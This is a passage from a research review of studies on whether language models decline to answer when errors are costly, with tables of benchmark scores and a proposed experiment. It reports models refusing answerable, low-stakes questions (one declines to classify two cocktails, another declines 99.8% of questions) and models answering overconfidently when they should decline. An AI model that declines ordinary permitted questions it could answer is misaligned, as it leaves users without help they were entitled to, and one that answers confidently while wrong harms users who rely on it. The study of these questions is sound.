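Inferring the stakes or asking about them helps only if the assistant then acts on what it learns. Suppose the carer replies that he is about to give the painkiller. The assistant should now answer only if its confidence is above 0.98. If it still answers at 0.9, he loses 4 on average, the same as if it had never asked.

An assistant that adjusts only partly still gets much of the benefit of knowing who is asking, because the loss from a wrong threshold grows with the square of its distance from the right one. If it moves halfway from the single threshold of 0.85 to the right one for each group, it uses about 0.68 for students and 0.92 for carers and gets three quarters of the benefit. Moving a tenth of the way gets it 19%.

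Researchers have tested this by putting the error cost or the threshold in the prompt. These tests are easier than answering a real user because the model doesn't have to work out how much an error matters.

### When the prompt states a penalty

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining, and told the model to score as high as possible. Declining earned nothing. In the harshest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so answering scored better on average than declining only if the chance of being right was above 0.89. In the most lenient, a right answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, which lowered that threshold to 0.11.

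The table shows the six models' average scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model scores 1 if it answers every question correctly and 0 if it declines every question.

| What the model was given | +1 / −8 | +1 / −4 | +4 / −1 | +8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of points | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| The points, in one prompt | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| The points, with the task split into three calls | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

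Stating the scoring rule in a single prompt hardly changed the scores. Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme case where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When errors carried no penalty, they still declined some questions.

The same models did far better in a gamble with no question to answer, where they could choose one of four options, such as boxes, or refuse to play. When playing could never be worthwhile, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh payoffs against odds, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

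Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer, this raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in one prompt helped little. In one sample output, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and answered. In another, a model with the same confidence skipped the calculation and mistakenly declined because the possible loss looked too large.

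Splitting the task lowered the average score slightly when the penalty for errors was low, probably because the models declined questions that were worth a guess. When the penalty was high, the average score on GPQA was still below zero, so the models would have done better to decline every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar test, RiskEval, on newer models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The test varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from GPQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions that models often got wrong).

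The models rarely declined to answer, and raising the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 barely changed that. Their stated confidence didn't change, which is correct, because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they failed to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer, and telling them to do so made almost no difference.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

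A developer can instead have a program decide whether to show the model's answer. The program collects the answer and the model's stated confidence, and shows the answer only if the confidence is at least L/(1 + L). Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the recorded answers. The next table gives results for six of their ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty. Declining every question would again score 0.

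| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

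The rule improved every model's score, but GPT-5-nano's gain came mostly from withholding wrong answers. At these penalties the threshold is at least 0.91, and the model's stated confidence averaged 0.51, so the program must have withheld nearly all of its answers. Its score of −0.004 is about what it would get by never answering.

The table also shows two different faults. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was low enough that following the rule would have prevented heavy losses, but the model did not act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was often very confident in wrong answers, so applying the rule removed only about 40% of its loss, and the remaining loss was still large. A developer can fix the first fault with a few lines of code, but fixing the second requires better confidence estimates.

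### When the prompt states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed "open-rubric" questions, which state how right answers, wrong answers and declining are scored. In February 2026 they added such a rubric to the 4,326 SimpleQA questions they had used to test the remedy of answering twice. The rubric gave the model a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 and awarded that fraction of a point for declining. These thresholds correspond to error costs of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

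In all cases but one, the four models declined more as the threshold rose. The table shows how stating the rubric, without the remedy, changed their scores at the two lowest error costs.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
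| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored higher at L = 1 when told the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained nine points in accuracy under a rubric with instructions to guess freely. GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues tested separately, changed even more. It declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but only 1.5% when instructed to give its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

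At error costs of 3 and 9, however, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero (again without the remedy), so they would have done better to decline every question. A model can decline more as the threshold rises and still score below zero if it doesn't decline enough. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions at L = 3 and gets 70% of those right. It scores 0.6 × (0.7 − 3 × 0.3) = −0.12. If it answers only 50% at L = 9 and gets 80% of those right, it scores 0.5 × (0.8 − 9 × 0.2) = −0.5.

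Without a rubric, the remedy of answering twice lowered accuracy. With one, it raised the score of all four models at every error cost, including zero. (At zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

### Confidence inside the model

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (March 2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the RiskEval results, that models don't use their confidence at all in that decision. The study had four phases and used SimpleQA questions rewritten with four options each.

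In the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues required the models to answer. They took each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, and corrected these figures using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In the second phase, the models could also decline, and were told in the prompt that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline much better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

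In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects how often Google's open model Gemma 3 27B declines to answer. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was unsure, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on 500 new questions. The model declined about 28% of the questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. As its confidence rose, it answered more questions, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from the change in confidence and a quarter from a change in how the model used that confidence.

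In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. The next table compares three of the models. The weight is how many points the stated threshold must rise to offset one extra point of confidence. It would be 1 for a model that followed the instruction exactly. The last column shows the stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence is equally likely to answer or decline, which should be 80%.

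| Model | Threshold when none was stated | Implied error cost | Weight on own confidence | Even chance of answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 3.3 | 1.80 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 2.9 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 39% | 0.6 | 0.66 | 54% |

All three models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but only DeepSeek came close to following it. Gemma gave too little weight to its own confidence, and would decline more often than not even when it was 80% confident and had been told to answer above 60%. The second column shows that models can respond differently to the same general appeal to caution. GPT-4o acted as if an error were about five times as harmful as Gemma's behavior implied.

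Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold's effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and the published Gemma figures come from the one they chose because it made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%.

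### Payoffs, confidence and principles in one prompt

In *I-CALM* (April 2026), Zong, Li and colleagues tried to improve models' decisions about whether to answer by changing only the prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it how answers would be scored and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. Whenever a model declined, they made it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

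Each prompt's score for choosing what to withhold is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Declining at random scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, each part of the prompt helped.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
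| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Under the payoffs announced in the full prompt, however, GPT-5 mini answered too often. It would have earned about 0.34 per question, less than the 0.4 for declining everything. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% of questions and got 22% of those wrong, which would have earned about 0.45. But it was worse at selecting which questions to answer, with a score of 0.35, and the instruction doesn't suit every model, since Meta's small model Llama-3-8B declined 99.8% of the questions when given it.

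Changing the reward for declining affected GPT-5 mini's behavior far more than changing the penalty for an error, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. That increase should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.7 to 0.994. A model with this bias would respond more to being told it may decline than to being told a mistake could kill a child.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung found a similar effect of wording. They took mathematics questions that a model had reliably answered, removed the correct option and allowed the model to decline. When the prompt warned that all the options might be wrong, GPT-5-mini chose one about 13% of the time, whether the stated penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2. When the prompt stated the penalty without the warning, it did so 23.5% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, leaving out the warning raised the rate from 9%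 to 31%.

The steady 13% is weak evidence that the model ignored the penalty. A correct answer earned 4 points, so the three penalties set confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that was 40% sure of its choice should have answered under all three. The effect of the warning is harder to dismiss, because the warning changed neither the question nor the payoffs.

### Declining more without following the threshold

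A model that declines more when its prompt includes a scoring rule may be following the rule or responding only to the permission to decline. In November 2026, Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* distinguished between these explanations. Its main test used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), with prompts that followed Kalai and colleagues' template.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but the share of questions they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

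Moon also followed individual questions across thresholds. A model that declines a question at 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9 unless its confidence has changed. One of the 12 versions made such inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions. Averages may not show this, because a model can decline the same share of questions at each threshold but not the same questions.

In the next test, the models only had to compare two numbers in the prompt, without judging their own confidence. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain at a particular threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.04.

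Moon then had a program, rather than the model, apply the threshold to a confidence estimate. To get the estimate, Moon asked the model in a new chat whether its answer was correct, then adjusted the result to match how often such answers were right. With this method, a higher threshold could never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the program did clearly better than the models did when they decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, which made them decline too much. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on a harder-to-match set from another source, the program did worse than that line at 0.75. A developer who sets up such a program with trivia questions can't assume it will work for drug doses.

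### Why the results disagree

RiskEval found that models barely reacted to large penalties, while Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues found that models reacted clearly to thresholds. One possible explanation is that models have to convert a penalty into a threshold. A model told that an error loses 9 points must work out that it needs 90% confidence to answer, a step it can skip if it is given the threshold. Wu and colleagues found that separating the calculation from the question helped, which fits this explanation.

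It can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's small models did not adjust to thresholds either, and neither did Gemma until the prompt changed. Kalai and colleagues also report that a small trial with penalties gave similar results to their main rubric. But their printed example of a penalty also states the matching threshold, so the trial may not show what happens when a model has to convert the penalty into a threshold itself.

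The studies also treated declining differently. It earned no points in RiskEval or in the main tests by Wu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues gave credit for it, and in the fourth phase of the study by Kumaran and colleagues it meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-5 mini reacted strongly to a reward for declining, so these differences could matter as much as the difference between penalties and thresholds.

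The age of the models explains less than one might expect, since GPT-4o was too willing to guess in one study and too cautious in another. When Wu and colleagues told it that an error would lose 8 points, its score on GPQA hardly changed, from −3.34 to −3.21. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, according to Moon, it declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The prompts differed in more than how they stated the stakes, because Wu and colleagues had the model reason before answering and Kumaran and colleagues allowed it only a single number. Size may matter more than age, since Moon's models were much smaller than those that reacted, but no study has compared small and large models with all these prompts.

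The difficulty of the questions affects models' scores more than it affects their reactions to the penalty. Answering almost everything may be reasonable on GSM8K, where a model that knows nearly all the answers loses little by ignoring the penalty. On HLE, where models know few of the answers, doing the same loses many points when the penalty is high. Difficulty doesn't explain why models declined so little on HLE, since hard questions give them the most reason to decline.

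The remaining disagreement is about whether models judge their confidence poorly or use it poorly, and they do both, in different proportions. GPT-5-nano failed to act on low confidence that was a useful sign of error, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence often gave no sign that it was wrong. RiskEval may overstate how much models ignore their own confidence, because it compares their decisions with the confidence they state in words. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence is only loosely related to the probabilities behind an answer, and that each helps to predict when a model declines, so a decision that contradicts a model's stated confidence may still follow from its internal confidence.

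None of these experiments varied the error cost for the models that led AA-Omniscience in November 2026. Kim and Jung tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5, but only at one penalty, where it chose a wrong option on 19% of the questions it had reliably answered before. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience shows that it declines when it doesn't know. That is useful at any error cost, but it leaves open whether the model would decline more for the carer than for the student.

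### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by using Moon's design on large current models as well as on GPT-4o and a few small ones. Every model would get the same questions under several prompts, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 99. Some prompts would state only the penalty, some only the threshold and some both. They would also vary whether the prompt mentions declining, whether declining earns anything, and whether the prompt gives the probability that the answer is right.

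| If the main problem is | The experiment should find that |
|---|---|
| Converting a penalty into a threshold | Models adjust when told the threshold, but not when told only the penalty |
| Noticing that declining is allowed | Mentioning it raises declining by about the same amount at every error cost |
| Judging confidence | Models adjust well when the prompt supplies the probability, but the outside rule still lets through many errors |
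| Using confidence | Models adjust poorly even with the probability supplied, while the outside rule works well |

To make the results easier to interpret, researchers should include enough questions on which each model's confidence lies between the lowest and highest thresholds, because only on these should changing the threshold change the model's response. They should also report results for every paraphrase of a prompt, not only the one that works best, since a user asking about a dose won't test many wordings first.

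Developers could use the outcome to decide what to change. If models struggle to convert the error cost into a confidence threshold, a line of code can do it before the prompt reaches the model. If models use their confidence poorly, the developer can apply the threshold outside the model, or train the model with thresholds in its prompts, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does. If their confidence is wrong, neither a clearer prompt nor a threshold applied outside the model will protect the carer.

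## Whether models can judge an error cost nobody has stated

The carer won't tell the assistant that L is 49 or that it should answer only above 98% confidence. He may mention the bottle or say nothing about his situation. The assistant then has to recognise for itself that an error would do more harm to him than to the student, and require more confidence before answering him. A model may be able to recognise the difference without acting on it. It may pick the carer every time when asked which of the two has more to lose, and still apply the same confidence threshold to both.

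### Ranking errors by the harm they do

UtilityBench, which Lei and colleagues published in October 2026, attaches an error cost to each of 15,000 questions. Half have answers and come from 17 existing tests of medicine, law, coding and other subjects. The other half rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, so a model should decline them.

Lei and colleagues set the costs by having language models compare questions in sets of four. In each set, the models picked the question where a definite but wrong answer would do the most harm if an ordinary adult relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. Two models judged each of the 18,750 sets, and up to three more judged it if the first two disagreed. Each question appeared in five sets on average.

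The researchers then placed all the questions on one scale using a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rate chess players from their results. If the judges would call an error on question A worse than an error on question B nine times in ten, A's cost is nine times B's. The researchers set the median cost at 2, because studies of choices about money suggest that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. A question about treating a tremor got 14.6, one about the legal definition of hearsay got 4.8, and one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism got 0.9.

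The scale is better evidence of the order of the costs than of their size. A ratio of nine between two errors means that the judges usually agreed on which was worse, not that one was nine times as bad. If every judge thought one error slightly worse than another, the method would still place them far apart on the scale. The choice of median cost also affects when a model should answer. At UtilityBench's usual penalty of 2 for needless declining, a model should answer an answerable question of median cost however unsure it is. If the median were set at 10, the order of the costs would be the same, but the model should answer that question only if its confidence were above 0.73.

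### Agreement with people

Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Models and people can easily reach some agreement, since almost anyone would rate an error on a medical question as more costly than one on film trivia. The researchers therefore shuffled the costs the models had assigned among questions from the same dataset, which kept the differences between datasets but removed any agreement about questions within them. None of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as the observed 0.71. So models and people also agree to some extent about questions within a dataset, although the test doesn't measure how much of the 0.71 comes from this.

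The agreement was also between people and a panel of models. It rose with the number of judgements combined, so one assistant judging one question would probably agree less well with people. People can also be wrong about harm. The students judged how bad an error seemed, and nobody tracked what errors did to real users.

Even a perfect ranking of questions would not distinguish the carer from the student, because both ask the same question and UtilityBench assigns it one cost. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on what the user knows, what alternatives they have and whether someone can correct the error in time. A model that can rank questions has a sensible starting point for each subject, but it still needs to use cues about the person asking.

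### How 20 models scored

UtilityBench's main measure, UtilityAUC, rewards a model for useful replies and subtracts more for more harmful errors. It ranks the model's replies by a score such as confidence, keeps the highest-scoring ones and treats the rest as declined. It calculates the average benefit to users for every possible number of replies kept, then averages the results. The final figure ranges from 0 for the worst possible set of replies to 1 for the best.

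In the main comparison, every answer got the same score and every refusal got a lower one, so the result depended on which questions a model answered and the cost of its errors, not on how it ranked its answers. The models used their lowest reasoning settings and no tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The table shows six of the 20 models.

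| Model | UtilityAUC | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | All questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 72% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 59% | 66% |

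GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and the older GPT-5 answered 61%, but Sol scored slightly lower because it also answered many questions that had no answer. One of those questions described a woman with a tremor in both hands and asked which of four drugs was best, without giving a diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer.

More reasoning had a similar effect. Lei and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning. With it, all four gave more right answers but also answered more of the unanswerable questions. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.06 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 and hardly changed for the other two.

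A high UtilityAUC doesn't show that a model judges error costs well, because a model could ignore them and still score well by spotting the unanswerable questions, which make up half the benchmark. Gemini 3.6 Flash led the table, but it declined to say what kind of drink two cocktails are, even though the text supplied with the question called both of them cocktails and the error cost was only 1.1.

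A comparison of Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash across subjects gives more direct evidence. A model that considered the harm an error would do should require more confidence before answering in subjects where errors are more harmful, and so lose more there by declining needlessly. Lei and colleagues saw no comparable rise in those losses for either model, and concluded that each had a broadly stable tendency to answer or decline. However, the comparison doesn't hold confidence constant, so a model that knew more about the subjects where errors are more harmful could have applied a stricter threshold there without declining more often.

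### Telling models to consider the consequences

Lei and colleagues also tested whether models do better when a prompt tells them to think about costs without stating any. One prompt, the "refusal hint", was the general instruction from the main comparison. The other told the model to first assess the real-world consequences of a wrong answer, then be helpful if they were minor and cautious if they were serious. The table gives the UtilityAUC for each prompt.

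| Model | No added prompt | Refusal hint | Consider the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

Only DeepSeek's model did better when told to consider the consequences than with the general hint. Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did barely better with that instruction than with no added prompt. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to estimate the cost of an error on a single question in isolation.

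The benchmark may exaggerate the problem. Declining an unanswerable question earns a full point however little an error would matter, so a model loses points if it follows the instruction and is "helpful" on such a question when the error cost is low. It would be fairer to test whether models can act on error costs by comparing the prompts on only the answerable half of the questions, at equal confidence.

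### Reacting to stakes in the wrong way

Evidence suggests that models react to the seriousness of a situation without being told to. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with high-stakes prompts. Adding this pattern while a model answered a low-stakes question produced more disclaimers and words such as "carefully", and subtracting it during a high-stakes question made the reply more direct. The replies were poor, though, and one answered a question about leaving a steady job to become an artist by advising the user to end an abusive relationship. The experiment also changed the tone of advice, which doesn't show that a model can decide whether a fact is certain enough to give.

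*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, September 2026) varied the stakes to study how 12 models apply professional rules. Its scenarios concern honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each has a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, and the professional rule requires the same conduct in both. Three language models judged whether the recommended action followed the rule.

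The models acted appropriately in 93.7% of high-stakes cases and 83.4% of low-stakes ones, counting partial matches as half. The same rule applied to both, so the ideal difference was zero, and the gap shouldn't be read as sensible adaptation to the stakes. Naming the profession or changing the model's role from adviser to decision-maker made a difference of only about one point.

The average also hides large reversals. When a medical scenario called for honesty, Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule in every high-stakes case but scored only 8.8% at low stakes, where it tended to leave out information that seemed minor. When a medical scenario called for confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B's score falling from 92.5% to 30%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute both results to a tendency for models to disclose more when a situation seems more serious,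 whether or not they should.

The overall difference was between 9 and 11 points under each of the three judges, but some individual results were less secure. A 78-point gap in one group of national-security cases disappeared under one judge. No professional had checked the scenarios. Most importantly for the carer, the study measured how models act when values are involved, not whether they decline when they lack knowledge. A model that reveals more in an emergency might also be more willing to give a dose it is unsure of, or it might be more careful about stating uncertain facts than about revealing secrets.

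### Noticing a problem without acting on it

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) gives a clearer example of a gap between judgement and action. Three models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. Pia's missing details always matched the previous structure, but Lisa's did not in eight cases out of 12. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn which speaker to trust.

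When the models had to rate their confidence from 1 to 4, all three gave lower ratings to Lisa's incomplete instructions than to Pia's. The difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ratings for complete instructions were equally high for both speakers.

Bila and colleagues then replaced the ratings with a chance to ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and each question deducted 5. A model that asked a question and built correctly therefore earned 5 points. Guessing earned 10 with Pia but lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, so the best policy was to ask Lisa about every missing detail and never ask Pia.

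| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the largest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it never asked her a question. By the arithmetic above, that lost it about 100 points over her 12 incomplete instructions. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail whoever was speaking, which lost it about 59 points with Pia. In a similar experiment, human participants who asked questions directed more of them to Lisa than to Pia, even though they got no replies.

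The models in this study knew how many points they would lose for an error or for asking a question. They had to infer how reliable the speaker was, which affects p, not L. The result is still a warning for developers who test an assistant by asking it to rate the stakes, because an accurate rating may not affect what the assistant does next.

### Existing tests with different askers

Kalai and colleagues suggest testing judgement and action together by hiding the scoring from the model and giving each question penalties that suit its context. A model then scores well only if it can tell which errors are serious. They note that hidden scoring is closer to ordinary use, and that assessing different harms is difficult.

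The most direct test would be to ask a model the same factual question several times, changing only a cue that implies the stakes without stating them. No published study appears to have done this and measured how often models decline to answer, although some come close.

One relevant experiment, mentioned earlier, tested how models explain probabilities to patients. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) gave four commercial models 800 patient-style prompts containing words such as "rare" and "likely". The models more often avoided giving a number when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe, according to *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* in Becker's Hospital Review. That might be caution about a serious error, but it might also be a reaction to emotional language, in which case a calm carer would get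 no extra protection. The study also asked what a word means to a patient, which has a less definite answer than a question about a drug's maximum dose.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only who was asking. The study put 50 harmless questions about safety to five open models, either with no introduction or with a sentence presenting the user as a patient, a physician or a researcher. Safety warnings appeared in 91% of replies to anonymous users, 99% to patients, 94% to physicians and 90% to researchers. But the patient's sentence said that a doctor had "just prescribed this", even when the question was about a ladder or a grease fire, so the models may have responded to the mention of medication. The study counted warnings, not refusals, so it can't show whether any model applied a stricter threshold.

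### A matched test

A better test would take factual questions that both a student and a carer might ask, and add one sentence to each that suggests what the user is about to do without mentioning errors, scores or declining. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose, adding signs of doubt to clinical questions without changing the answer options or the correct answer.

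To separate the stakes from the user's tone, the researchers could vary both.

| Tone | An error would do little harm | An error could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "I'm revising this for Friday." | "I'm measuring it out now." |
| Anxious | "I'm terrified of failing on Friday." | "I'm terrified, and I'm measuring it out now." |

A model that judges the stakes should be stricter in the right-hand column. A model that reacts to emotion would instead be stricter in the bottom row, so it would decline to help the anxious student but answer the calm carer.

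The test also needs a version with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding meaningless text usually left a model's average score almost unchanged but altered its results on individual questions. On the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, the average drop was as much as 53%. Suppose the sentence about measuring makes a model switch from answering to declining on 80 of 1,000 questions, and from declining to answering on 40. If the weather remark causes 40 switches each way, only the 40 extra switches to declining are likely to come from the stakes.

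Researchers would have to estimate the model's confidence separately for every version, because the added sentence might change its confidence as well as its caution. They could then find the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. If that confidence is 0.60 for the student and 0.75 for the carer, the model is acting as if L were 1.5 and 3. It has moved in the right direction, but it treats the carer's error as twice as harmful as the student's when it is 49 times as harmful. Researchers would also have to count hedged answers separately, because a model may add a warning for the carer without becoming less willing to give him the figure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people hedge more when the consequences are serious, and a model could have picked up this habit from their writing.

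If the model treats everyone alike, two further checks would locate the fault. In a new chat, the researchers could show it both messages and ask which user an error would hurt more. They could also state the confidence threshold in the prompt. If the model picks the right user and follows the stated threshold, it has both skills but doesn't combine them unprompted. A developer could then have it estimate the stakes in a separate step. If it picks the wrong user, asking the user about the stakes is safer than having the model infer them. If it ignores a stated threshold, its behaviour with the unstated cue is weak evidence of how well it judges harm.

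Hidden scoring would require a value of L for each version. Researchers could get one by applying UtilityBench's comparisons to whole messages, with judges comparing a dose question from someone revising with the same question from someone measuring out the drug. The correct L is the average across everyone who might write that message, rather than the carer's own 49, because some students mention a bottle too. Researchers can begin without these values, because to check whether a model is stricter with the carer than with the student, they only need to know which of the two has more to lose.

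## How people respond to questions and to hedged answers

How well asking and hedging work depends on the user as well as the model. The carer may resent a question, or answer it and then trust the dose too much. He may read "I'm about 80% sure" and give the drug anyway. The calculations so far used made-up values for both risks. They assumed that the effort of answering a question equals 5% of the value of a right answer, and that a hedge keeps 80% of the benefit of right answers and 25% of the harm of wrong ones. Experiments with people provide rough estimates to replace the values for hedges, but less evidence about the burden of a question.

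### When people choose to ask

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied when people ask a question instead of acting. In their first experiment, 125 participants took roles such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could list every drink, list only one kind or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste. With only four, being unsure made no clear difference, because they could easily list them all.

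The researchers explain this with expected regret, R, which is the average loss from acting now instead of with full information, and so the value of a question that removes all doubt. In their fitted model, the chance of asking is

1/(1 + e^(−3.6(R − 0.18))).

A perfectly suited answer is worth 1, and listing eight drinks loses 0.32 of that. A bartender with no idea of the customer's taste therefore has R = 0.32 and asks about 62% of the time. With four drinks, R is 0.11 and the bartender asks 44% of the time. The value of R at which the bartender asks half the time, 0.18, could represent the effort of asking, but Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary that effort.

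The second experiment, with 120 participants, varied the number of options and how bad a mistake would be. In a mild case, a friend asked for a pot from one of several closed cabinets. In a serious one, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act. Having two options instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and a third option did not raise it further. More serious consequences raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points and lowered the rating for acting by 6.6. People did respond to the stakes, but much less than to their own doubt. Because participants were the ones asking, the results don't show how people feel about being asked.

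### When an assistant asks

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before it replied. One of the three replies met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
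|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
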